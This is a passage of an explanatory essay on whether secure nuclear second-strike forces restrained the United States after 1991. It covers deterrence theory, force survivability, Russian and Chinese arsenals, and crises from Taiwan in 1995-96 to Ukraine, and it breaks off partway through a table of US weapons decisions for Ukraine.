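# Secure nuclear second-strike forces as a limit on a dominant power

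## What a secure second strike is, and why it mattered after 1991

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. It is "secure" if no attack could reliably prevent it. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s with the Soviet Union in mind. It took on a different importance after 1991, when the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal in conventional military power. The United States could now defeat weaker countries and sometimes overthrow their governments. It could not dictate to Russia or China in the same way, and one common explanation is that both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

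The United States had far stronger conventional forces than any other state. In the 2000s, its ocean-going war fleet was larger than those of the seventeen other countries that had one combined, according to the political scientist Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics*. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army, and American forces drove it out of Kuwait at a loss of 148 Americans killed in combat. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* counts four American wars against other states in the two decades after the Cold War, fought over Kuwait, over Kosovo, in Afghanistan and in Iraq. None of the opponents had nuclear weapons. Monteiro classes them as "minor powers", which cannot deter the United States. He classes every other nuclear-armed state as a "major power", which has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. As he points out, these are definitions, so they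 describe the pattern of wars but do not explain it.

### Control and influence

Coercive control is the power to use threats to dictate a rival's core choices, such as those about its territory, government or armed forces. In 1999, after 78 days of NATO bombing, Serbia pulled its army out of Kosovo, then a Serbian province. In March 2003, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. When Saddam stayed, U.S.-led forces invaded and removed him from power. Weak states sometimes refused U.S. demands, but the United States could then take by force what it had failed to get by threat. No president gave Russia or China an ultimatum of that kind.

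Influence is much weaker. Sanctions, trade restrictions and military deployments can lead a government to change a policy, but it can still refuse. The United States went on pressing Russia in these ways, and it often ignored Russian wishes. Podvig (2001), in *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces in Transition*, describes two cases from 1999. In January, Washington proposed changing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, so that it could build a national one. In March, it began bombing Yugoslavia with its NATO allies. Russia objected to both but stopped neither, and its parliament could do little more than call off a vote on an arms treaty. Russia was also planning deep cuts in its arsenal at the time, but Podvig attributes most of them to a lack of money, so they are not clear evidence of obedience.

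Nuclear weapons may have limited the demands Russia had to face, though they gave it no veto over American policy. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-research organisation. He said the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet if Washington pushes on something as important to Russia as its territory or the survival of its regime, Moscow can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

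*Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age* (Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov, 2018) sets out the underlying theory that an adversary is unlikely to try to conquer a state with survivable nuclear weapons, because the adversary could be annihilated in return. But Gavin, a historian, also asks readers to imagine that the United States scrapped all its strategic nuclear forces. Probably no one would invade, given the country's two oceans, weak neighbours and the strongest conventional forces in the world. Similar doubt applies to Russia and China, which are huge countries with large armies. Perhaps no American president would have wanted to fight a war of conquest against either of them, even if neither had possessed nuclear weapons.

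### Striking first and striking second

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed the belief, common at the time, that any state with hydrogen bombs could deter any other. A journalist had written that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs could hold off an enemy with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in extraordinarily strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. On this view, an arsenal's size matters much less than its survivability, the likelihood that enough of it would survive an attack to retaliate.

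Counterforce means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack meant to destroy those forces before the enemy can use them. A state that could do this to any rival's long-range forces would have nuclear primacy. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), by contrast, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. How much damage counts as destruction is a matter of judgement. In 1964 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that deterrence required threatening 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population, among other targets (Payne, Harvey and colleagues, 2023, *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for Tripolar Deterrence*).

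Lieber and Press (2016) write in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could disarm the other, because each had too many weapons, on too many kinds of carrier, for the inaccurate missiles of the day to destroy. In 2006 the same two political scientists drew attention by calculating that the United States might by then be able to disarm Russia. But a second strike can restrain a stronger state even if it falls short of mutual assured destruction. A country with twenty long-range missiles cannot destroy the United States as a society, but it might destroy several American cities.

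### How weapons survive, and how they fail to

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or building more of them. A missile silo, a reinforced underground tube, relies on hardening. The enemy knows where it is, so the missile survives only if the incoming warhead explodes too far away to break the silo open. According to the Belfer Center's 2017 policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

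Adding sites helps only if the defender can afford it. Strategists compare the two sides' costs using the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. Wohlstetter thought spreading bombers over more bases had a poor ratio, because an extra base costs far more than the one extra weapon an enemy needs to hit it.

A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile. It has little armour, so it survives by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that mobile launchers and submarines have always been fairly easy to destroy once found, and that the difficulty for an attacker was finding them all. Russia and China both have road-mobile missiles. The United States has none because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, the public would not tolerate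 nuclear weapons on the highway.

The ballistic missile submarine (SSBN), a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles, has the best hiding place because radar barely penetrates seawater, which also distorts sound. The boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. But a submarine in port is an easy target, and the safety of one at sea depends on how quiet it is. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War.

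Bombers are the most exposed on the ground. They need enough warning to take off, and then they have to get past air defences. Keeping them in the air is expensive. Wohlstetter found that American bombers in the mid-1950s flew about 31 hours a month, or some 4 percent of the time. Even a non-nuclear attack can catch them at their bases. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukrainian drones did this to Russian strategic bombers in Operation Spider's Web.

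### Alert, warning and command

How much of a nuclear force would survive a first strike depends on its alert level at the time. On normal peacetime alert, many submarines are in port and many launchers are in their garrisons. On crisis alert, once war seems possible, they disperse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of* reports that Russian missile submarines made no deterrent patrols in 2002 and only three in 2005. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reported that China did not mount warheads on its missiles until it was preparing to launch them. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore be the most likely to succeed, but that is also when an attacker has the least reason to start a nuclear war.

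A state that doubts its missile silos would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. This makes the accuracy of the attacker's missiles matter less, but it risks starting a war over a false alarm. The United States and Russia both keep their land-based missiles on high alert, as the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller (2021) explains.

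Leaders also need sensors, command posts and communication links to learn of an attack and order a reply. Together these are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a 1959 study by Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, stressed that this system must survive the attack it is meant to deter. A submarine that survives but receives no order adds nothing to a second strike unless its crew has authority to fire without one.

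### Russia and China in the 1990s

Russia inherited an enormous nuclear force that it could not afford to maintain. At the start of 1997 it had 762 land-based missile systems, credited under treaty rules with 3,700 warheads, according to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a study written in Moscow in the late 1990s by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies. About 360 of the missiles were road-mobile. The missile submarine fleet had fallen from 62 boats in 1991 to 26. A submarine lasts 25 or 30 years if it gets a major overhaul every seven or eight years, but only 10 or 15 without one. Russia was missing overhauls, and the centre expected that by 2000 as few as ten boats would be up to date on repairs. It estimated that Russia's annual defence budget would probably be no more than $22 billion, compared with $248 billion for the United States in 1998.

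Russia's warning network was decaying too. The centre judged that in peacetime the network could not reliably support launch on warning, because it guaranteed enough time only against American land-based missiles. In a crisis, with the whole system on alert, radars would detect warheads 10 to 15 minutes before impact, which was enough. A radar at Skrunda in Latvia shut down in 1998, and from June 1999, Podvig reports, Russia had no working satellites of the type meant to detect launches from the oceans. *The Russians and Their Nukes*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1997, reported that Russian generals also worried that Western precision weapons could wear down their nuclear forces without any nuclear use.

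Still, a great deal was left. Podvig expected Russia to be able to deploy at most 1,100 long-range warheads by 2010. Even that would be far more than enough to ruin the United States if most of them survived. (Russia has since replaced much of its Soviet equipment, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts its stockpile for all ranges at about 4,400.)

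China's position was much weaker. The DF-5 was its only missile able to reach Washington. China reportedly had only four of them in the early 1990s and about twenty by the middle or end of the decade, according to *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros). The DF-5s sat in fixed silos and used liquid fuel, which was slow and dangerous to load. China's bombers had no shelters, and its only missile submarine made no deterrent patrols before a refit in the mid-1990s. The country had no early warning of missile attack, and a first strike could have knocked out the radio links to its forces. *China's Nuclear Modernization* (Cirincione 1999) compares the twenty DF-5s with 5,500 American warheads on land- and sea-based missiles, which works out to 275 warheads for each DF-5.

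Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping both wanted nuclear weapons to deter nuclear attack and resist coercion, and both thought a few surviving weapons would be enough. It is seriously doubtful that any would have survived a first strike in 1995, which makes China a difficult case for the claim that secure second-strike forces limit a dominant power. If the United States could not dictate to China even then, either a small chance of losing a city is enough to restrain a great power, or something other than China's second-strike force restrained the United States. Ludvik points out that it has always been uncertain whether small arsenals would survive an attack, and that stronger enemies have considered attacking them, yet no such crisis has ended in a disarming strike. He credits conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography. China has greatly expanded its forces since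 1995, and *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) lists three new silo fields among the additions.

### Three ways to remove a second strike

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who gave the 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, reduces the attacker's options to three: destroy the weapons, block the order to fire them by disabling NC3, or intercept them after launch.

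Suppose a state has N warheads, a share s of them survives an attack, the launch order gets through with probability c, and a share d of those launched penetrates the defences. On average, N × s × c × d warheads arrive. If a hypothetical attack destroys 90 percent of the weapons but leaves the command system intact, and defences then stop half of the warheads launched in return, a state that began with 1,000 warheads lands 50 on average, and one that began with 20 lands one. These averages can mislead, because an average of one could mean that none arrive or that three do, and a command failure would stop every launch at once.

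Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, by destroying them first or intercepting them. Cutting the number of warheads that get through from 1,000 to 50 might matter a great deal to a country already at war. But it is hard to think of a demand on Russia that would be worth 50 warheads hitting American cities.

### What could count as evidence

Deterrence theorists can explain why a risk of retaliation should limit what a strong state demands, but only the historical record can show whether leaders behave that way. Case histories give the most direct evidence of what leaders feared, but there are few crises to study, and an attack that nobody launched leaves little evidence. Statistical studies cover more disputes, but nuclear-armed states tend to be powerful in other ways too, which makes the effect of their nuclear weapons hard to isolate. Calculations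 of a disarming strike estimate what weapons could do, but they depend on assumptions about accuracy and warning that a president might not want to rely on. The expensive forces that Russia and China chose to build also provide some evidence of which threats their governments took seriously.

There is less evidence about the future. Engineers can estimate how many sensors it would take to follow a truck or a submarine, and how the other side could disrupt the tracking. Forecasts about artificial intelligence make larger claims on less evidence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance. Nobody can test this against a past case, because no state has yet had such a lead over a nuclear-armed rival and tried to use it.

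## Deterrence theory: why possible retaliation should limit coercion

Russia could not destroy the United States without being destroyed in return, so it is not obvious why its nuclear threat should protect anything beyond its own survival. After an American nuclear attack on Moscow, a Russian president would have little left to lose by retaliating. But the United States coerced Serbia with conventional bombing and overthrew Saddam Hussein with a conventional army. If it had tried the same against Russia, it is unclear whether a Russian president would have started a nuclear war over a conventional defeat, knowing that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons.

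During the Cold War, many Western strategists believed that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe. They wanted American nuclear weapons to deter one, although using those weapons might have been suicidal. Much of deterrence theory comes from their attempts to explain how such a threat could work. After 1991, Russia became the side with weaker conventional forces and needed such a threat to work.

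### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling (1980, first published 1960) proposed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a state can threaten to take part in a process that might end in nuclear war, instead of threatening to start one. The state is then telling its opponent, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The uncertainty comes from things that leaders do not fully control, such as false alarms, panic, mechanical failure or a misreading of the enemy's intentions. These dangers grow in a crisis, when forces go on alert and each side worries that the other may shoot first, and they grow further in a limited war. So a country that attacks a nuclear power risks all-out war even if neither government would choose one.

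Schelling compares this to two people in a boat. If one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it. If he starts rocking the boat, the threat is more impressive because the boat may go over whether he wants it to or not, but this requires him to put the boat in real danger.

The risk also builds up over time. Schelling imagines subjecting an enemy, and oneself, to a 1 percent chance of enormous disaster for every week the enemy refuses to comply. He treats this as roughly like inflicting 1 percent of the disaster each week. The total chance of disaster would reach about 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year.

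Schelling argues that it is easier to stop an opponent from acting than to make him act, which partly explains why a danger both sides share could favour the weaker one. A driver who parks across a road leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash. To move the parked car by threats, the other driver has to drive at it and somehow become unable to stop. Washington would be in the moving driver's position if it demanded that Russia surrender territory or change its government.

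In 1961 Schelling applied the idea to West Berlin, a Western outpost surrounded by much larger Soviet-bloc forces. Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes the memo that reached President Kennedy. In it, Schelling advised that if the United States ever used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should choose targets to raise Soviet fears of a general war, since destroying the target mattered less than the signal. Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken the signal for the start of a full attack, and that a president who knew this would have had reason to fire everything at once or nothing at all. Schelling explains well why war with a nuclear power is frightening, but turning that fear into a usable plan is much harder.

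### Why superiority stops helping

Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argues that a state does not gain the upper hand just because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. Britain came out of the Second World War worse off than it went in, but fighting made sense because giving in to the Nazis would have been worse. An all-out nuclear war between two states that can destroy each other would not make sense even by that standard, because both would have done better to make the concessions needed to avoid it.

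American officials often used a different measure. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 defined a sufficient nuclear force as one that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union after a war. Jervis calls this reasoning apolitical because it ignores what the war was for and whether the less damaged side would regret fighting it. A country that lost forty cities would hardly feel it had won, even if its enemy had lost eighty.

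Another political scientist, John Mueller, thought nuclear weapons were irrelevant because the Second World War had been terrible enough to deter the great powers from fighting another. He compared conventional war to a jump from a fifth-floor window, which deters almost as well as a jump from the fiftieth. Jervis replied that leaders can persuade themselves that a conventional war will be quick, with few losses, as it was for Germany in 1940 and Israel in 1967. They can also stop such a war before the losses become unbearable, whereas a nuclear war might be over in hours. But a quick conquest of a country the size of Russia or China is hard to imagine, so Mueller's objection is still partly persuasive for wars against them.

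In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) extended the argument to small arsenals. The United States then had about ten thousand strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about six thousand, and he thought the ratio made neither country safer. He argued that once leaders face the question of losing one city or two, or two cities or ten, they stop thinking about running risks and look for ways to avoid them.

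If the balance of forces does not settle a dispute, the outcome may depend on the balance of resolve, which is how much each side cares about the dispute and how much danger it will accept over it. Waltz thought a state defending its own territory would usually care more than a state trying to take it, and that the attacker would know this. He therefore doubted that nuclear blackmail could often work. He thought a threat might succeed if only one country had the bomb, or if the country making the threat had already lost many soldiers in the fight, as the United States had in Korea by 1953, but that otherwise nobody would believe it.

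A nuclear attack on Russia would probably bring nuclear retaliation, and a conventional war could become nuclear without anyone planning it. Any war over something Russia would fight desperately to keep therefore carries some chance of ruin for the United States, which has much less at stake. Both governments can see this, so an American threat to start such a war is hard to believe, and Moscow will not give up anything important because of a threat it does not believe.

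Jervis developed this into a general theory in his 1989 book, *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. Nina Tannenwald, a contributor to Gavin's roundtable, quotes its predictions that if nuclear weapons have the effects they should, the superpowers will stay at peace, crises will be rare, and political outcomes will depend little on who is ahead in nuclear or conventional arms.

### A single dominant power

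Jervis and Waltz were writing mainly about two superpowers of comparable strength. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, asks what happens when one state has far more conventional power than all the others. In the past, weaker states had to match a dominant power, alone or in alliance, because inferior armies left them open to conquest. Monteiro argues that a small nuclear arsenal can now prevent conquest if it can survive an attack and then devastate the attacker. Russia and China could thus ensure their survival after 1991 without restoring a balance of power.

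After the Cold War, states without nuclear weapons were worse off because they could no longer turn to Moscow for protection. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for fourteen of the twenty-three years after 1989. He also explains why American threats against these states so often ended in war. Coercion requires a credible threat to punish refusal and a credible promise to leave the target alone if it complies. Overwhelming power makes the threat more credible but the promise less so, since nothing prevents the dominant state from making new demands.

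Monteiro's theory uses nuclear weapons to distinguish major powers from minor ones. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), Jeffrey Taliaferro objected that this makes North Korea, with its ruined economy, a "major power" alongside China, while Japan and Germany are minor ones. Monteiro conceded that the grouping was awkward but kept it because he wanted to separate states that could defend themselves from states that could not. He also allowed that new technology might one day make nuclear weapons obsolete, in which case they would no longer distinguish the two groups.

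*The myth of the nuclear revolution* (Craig and Amadae, 2021) applies the argument to the years after the Cold War. It claims that the United States could not turn its preponderance into primacy because Russia and China kept their second-strike forces, which made it too dangerous to invade either country or "even to seriously coerce them". The paper, a book review, makes this claim in passing and offers no evidence from American decisions, so it repeats the theory's prediction without testing it.

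### How large a chance of retaliation is enough?

These theorists disagree about how sure retaliation has to be. In the 1950s, advocates of "minimum deterrence" said a country needed only enough weapons to devastate its enemy's cities. If 500 hydrogen bombs would do that, they argued, it hardly mattered whether the enemy had 5,000. Wohlstetter thought the doctrine was popular because it was a facile way to hold down defence spending. He thought a state had to work hard to be sure it could retaliate at all.

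Waltz thought deterrence required much less. An enemy need only believe that some warheads might survive its attack. A small nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals think it had more. To disarm it, an attacker would have to know how many weapons there were and where, and be sure that nobody would move or fire them first. Waltz argued that uncertainty about these things deters an attack. In 1962 the American air force's Tactical Air Command promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90 percent of them, but it would not guarantee destroying them all.

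Lieber and Press, who made the 2006 calculation about disarming Russia, later distinguished four standards for judging whether a nuclear arsenal can deter an attack. Craig and Amadae list them, from least to most demanding, as existential deterrence, minimum deterrence, assured retaliation and assured destruction. Even a small and vulnerable arsenal is enough for existential deterrence. Lieber and Press judge that the Soviet Union met this lowest standard in 1950 and the highest only in 1965.

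Suppose that disarming a rival would be worth 2 units to the attacker, and that retaliation would do the attacker 100 units of damage. If p is the chance of retaliation, the attack has an expected value of 2 − 100p, which is positive only if p is below 2 percent. In general, the highest acceptable chance of retaliation is the gain divided by the damage. The table shows this threshold under different assumptions.

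| Situation | Gain | Cost of retaliation | Highest acceptable chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| A minor dispute | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% |
| A very valuable prize | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| A leader who dreads the loss ten times as much | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| A leader willing to gamble, who counts the loss at a fifth of its size | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| A leader who sees a 30% chance that the rival will strike first | 2 | 100 | 32% |

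The last row is the most worrying. The attacker is comparing a strike with waiting, and waiting already has an expected loss of 30. This assumes that an enemy first strike would also cause a loss of 100, and that attacking removes the danger of one. A retaliatory force that looks adequate on an ordinary day might not be adequate in a crisis, when each government suspects the other of preparing to attack.

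In calmer conditions, 2 percent is a very demanding standard for the attacker. If a rival has twenty missiles, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all twenty is only 12 percent. To bring the chance of any survivor below 2 percent, the attacker would need to be about 99.9 percent sure of destroying each missile. Some survivors might fail to launch, which helps the attacker a little, but no president could know these probabilities that precisely.

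By Wohlstetter's standard, China's twenty vulnerable DF-5s were no reliable deterrent in 1995. But even if an adviser had told the president that a strike had a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the 10 percent chance that at least one survived would have been five times the risk the starting case allows. Waltz's standard was easier to meet because the United States had so little to gain from disarming China in peacetime. If the two countries had been close to war, Wohlstetter's concern about vulnerability would have mattered much more.

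The damage that retaliation would do is also uncertain. In the 1960s, planners estimated that 200 one-megaton warheads could meet McNamara's standard for assured destruction of the Soviet Union. Glaser and Fetter, in a 2016 article on American nuclear strategy toward China, explain that he chose this standard largely because more warheads would have added little damage, and not from a study of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. Later estimates included fires as well as blast, and suggested that 40 such weapons could kill 20 percent of the American population. When they wrote, China had about 45 missiles able to reach American cities, equivalent to between 45 and 90 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter thought the United States could easily destroy enough of them to keep China from meeting McNamara's standard. But that would require destroying only about half the force, and it is hard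 to believe that an American president would feel free to act while the other half remained.

### What the theory leaves exposed

Deterrence that depends on how much a country cares about what is threatened gives little protection to things it cares about less, and allies are the clearest example. Jervis notes that Vietnam conquered Cambodia and China attacked Vietnam, although both victims had nuclear-armed allies. Soviet and Chinese troops also fought on their border while both countries had nuclear weapons. In one version of this problem, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox, two sides may feel safer fighting at lower levels of violence if they are confident that neither will start an all-out nuclear war. This conflicts with Schelling's mechanism, which works only if people doubt that a small war will stay small.

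American allies had the same problem. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Western Europeans wondered whether the United States would risk those cities to defend theirs. Waltz gives this doubt as a main reason why Britain kept its nuclear force and France built one. Russia's clients had even less reason for confidence after 1991. Moscow objected to the bombing of Serbia, but everyone knew that Serbia was not worth a nuclear war to Russia.

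Trade is even harder to protect with nuclear weapons, because no one would believe a nuclear threat over a tariff. Monteiro accepts that a dominant power can still damage a nuclear rival by holding back its economic growth, and he predicts that the rival would then build up its conventional forces as well. He also expects nuclear powers to arm against a dominant state that tries to extend its military reach in their region. His forecast that American military dominance could last applies only if Washington avoids both policies.

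Some disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, fall between core and minor interests. In the debate that Wohlforth and colleagues published, Michael Beckley argued that if nuclear deterrence were as solid as Monteiro claimed, it would make the world safe for conventional war. On that logic, China could use force over Taiwan, confident that nuclear weapons would keep the fighting limited. Monteiro answered that any military conflict between nuclear powers carries a real risk of escalation, which ought to make both sides cautious. The theory does not predict which side would be more cautious. China might care more about Taiwan than the United States does, but Washington might see its other Asian alliances at stake. Resolve is hard to measure in advance, and it is tempting to conclude afterwards that the winner must have cared more.

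### The case for nuclear superiority

*The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, a 2020 book by Lieber and Press, attacks the whole theory. Their best argument concerns how states have behaved. If secure retaliation makes a country safe and superiority useless, nuclear powers should have built modest forces and relaxed. Yet seventy-five years into the nuclear age they were still competing hard, and the United States in particular was still looking for ways to destroy its rivals' weapons. Lieber and Press doubt that governments with so much at stake could have misunderstood their position for so long.

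They also point out that nuclear weapons have not prevented attacks on the states that own them. China fought the United States in Korea, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. They argue that the prospect of annihilation is not new either. Rome destroyed Carthage, and the fear of terrible losses did not stop the countries that fought the Second World War.

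Craig and Amadae reply that none of the attacked nuclear powers faced a major war with another nuclear power, the kind of war the theory predicts will not happen. That is fair, but the cases do confirm that nuclear weapons give poor protection to distant territory and secondary interests. Craig and Amadae also reject the comparison with Carthage, because Rome chose to destroy Carthage, whereas a general nuclear war would have wrecked countries such as Poland and Italy without anyone particularly wanting to punish them.

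Craig and Amadae explain the arms competition partly by distinguishing military planners, who prepared throughout the Cold War to win a nuclear war, from presidents, who gave ground in real crises to avoid one. Governments can also keep up a mistaken policy for decades, as the United States arguably did in refusing to recognise communist China. Jervis attributed the competition to "conventionalization", the habit of thinking about nuclear weapons with ideas that predate them. American officials might privately doubt that superiority had any military use and still want it because they thought the Russians believed in it, and that reasoning can sustain itself indefinitely.

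But the competition may also be evidence for the limit, because a government has little reason to spend heavily on escaping a constraint it does not feel. The record that Lieber and Press describe is evidence against the ideas that nuclear weapons make states feel safe and that a second-strike force stays secure without effort. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a secure force restrains a stronger rival while it remains secure.

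Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) challenges the theory in another way, by showing that the United States turned away from mutual assured destruction in the late Cold War and sought superiority. In 1980 President Carter, who had earlier supported the doctrine, signed a directive for a strategy closer to fighting a nuclear war. In a passage Tannenwald quotes in Gavin's roundtable, Green describes the nuclear balance as "more delicate, and its meaning more fluid" than the theory allows. He traces Carter's shift to new American interpretations of Soviet doctrine and civil defence. Craig and Amadae emphasise this because it means that no new Soviet weapon forced the change. Even so, leaders who think the balance matters may bargain harder when they are ahead and more timidly when they are behind. Jervis himself stressed the importance of beliefs in nuclear politics, so this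 belief is difficult to dismiss within his theory.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig accepts much of Schelling's account but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if a crisis is a contest in risk-taking, the side that would lose less in a nuclear war can take more risks and so should win more often. He has also tested this claim statistically on past crises.

The arithmetic used earlier shows where this argument is strong. Suppose two countries value what they are disputing equally, at 10. In an all-out war, one would lose 100 and the other, which has the better nuclear force, would lose only 50. The weaker side should give way once the chance of war passes 10 percent, while the stronger can hold out until 20 percent, so superiority could decide the dispute. But suppose the stronger side demands something worth 2 to itself and 60 to its rival, such as a change of government.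 The stronger side can then accept a 4 percent chance of war, twice what it could accept without its advantage, while its rival can accept 60 percent. To outlast its rival, the stronger side would have to cut its own losses to about 3, which comes close to disarming the rival completely.

Limited nuclear superiority should help most in disputes over allies and contested territory. Glaser and Fetter examine this possibility for the American alliances in East Asia, where damage limitation might strengthen Washington's position in a crisis with China and reassure Japan that the United States would keep its promises. They conclude that the benefit would be small, because American and allied conventional forces, together with the ordinary risk of escalation, should already deter a large Chinese attack. They consider the dangers much greater. If China feared that the United States was about to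 destroy its missiles, it might use some of them early.

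## Crises and threats: what case histories and statistics show

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya, and in October rebels killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up a nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Serbia, Iraq and Libya are the usual examples of what American presidents could do to governments without nuclear weapons. By contrast, when nuclear-armed Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, President Bush's advisers discussed bombing the mountain tunnel Russian troops were using and decided against it. The United States flew Georgian soldiers home from Iraq and sent relief supplies, but did not fight.

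Russia differs from Libya in many ways besides its nuclear weapons, so comparing the two cannot show that the weapons made the difference. Better evidence would be a case in which American leaders had a reason to use force and the conventional means to do it, but held back because they feared nuclear escalation.

### Taiwan, 1995–96

In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and took the visit as a step towards independence. It fired missiles into the sea near the island that summer and again in March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's presidential election. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

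By then China had made something close to a nuclear threat. In January 1996 Chas Freeman, a former American defence official, told the White House that a senior Chinese officer had told him the United States could no longer threaten China as it had in the 1950s, because Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. Clinton sent the carriers anyway. They stayed out of the strait between Taiwan and the mainland, which may have reflected some caution about escalation, but ships there would also have been easier targets for non-nuclear Chinese missiles and aircraft.

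Scholars disagree about who won the crisis. The International Crisis Behavior project, a database used in much of the statistical work on crises, records an American victory. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, call it a draw. China did not invade, but they see no good evidence that it meant to. Taiwan did not declare independence, and Washington weakened its support for the island, so China got some of what it wanted.

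Clinton was trying to stop China from attacking Taiwan. He made no demands about China's own territory, government or armed forces. The crisis therefore hardly tested whether China's twenty or so vulnerable missiles could protect anything vital.

### Pristina airport, 1999

In April 1999 President Boris Yeltsin warned that NATO's bombing of Serbia could lead to a European war and perhaps a world war. NATO went on bombing for two more months. On 12 June, just after the bombing ended, about 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and occupied Kosovo's main airport before NATO's peacekeepers reached it.

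NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways because he feared that Moscow would fly in reinforcements and claim a zone of its own. Mike Jackson, the British general in charge of the peacekeepers, refused, telling him, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Clark's superiors in Washington did not press the matter.

A skirmish with 200 soldiers could have become a world war only because they were Russian. Still, Jackson did not mention nuclear weapons, and he had other reasons for caution. Russia had just helped persuade Serbia to give in, and NATO wanted Russian cooperation in Kosovo. Force also turned out to be unnecessary. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let Russian transport planes cross their airspace, and the soldiers at the airport ran short of food and water. Russia eventually joined the peacekeeping force without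 getting its own zone, and the United States got most of what it wanted without a clash.

### Ukraine since 2022

In *The Role of Nuclear Weapons in the U.S.-Russian Relationship* (2016), Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, argued that any war between NATO and Russia would carry a serious risk of nuclear use. If Russia seized the Baltic states, NATO would probably have to strike heavily inside Russia to drive its forces out. Moscow might then use a few nuclear weapons to end the war before the United States could deploy its full conventional strength. Colby thought Washington could not remove this danger with a disarming strike, which would have to be essentially perfect to be worth trying.

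The same danger arose in Ukraine, even though it was not a NATO member. When Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, President Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. President Biden had already ruled out sending troops to Ukraine. He said that if Americans and Russians started shooting at each other, it would be a world war.

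In March, Biden rejected Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone, which would have required American pilots to shoot down Russian aircraft. The Pentagon turned down a Polish plan to transfer fighter jets to Ukraine through an American air base, saying that Moscow might see it as an escalation. It also postponed and later cancelled a routine test of a long-range missile. These are the clearest cases since 1991 of an American government publicly citing the risk of escalation as its reason for not acting.

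The United States did arm Ukraine, but it often refused a weapon or a permission at first and agreed later.

| Weapon or permission | Earlier position | When Washington agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets with a range of about 80 km | Biden would not send rockets that could strike into Russia | June 2022, after Ukraine promised not to fire them across the border |
| Abrams tanks | Pentagon officials called them too hard to run and maintain | January 2023 |
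| F-16 fighters | Biden said no in January 2023 | May 2023, when he agreed that allies could supply them |
| ATACMS missiles | Biden's national security adviser said in July 2022 that he wanted to avoid a third world war | Autumn 2023 for a shorter-range version, spring 2024 for the 300 km version |
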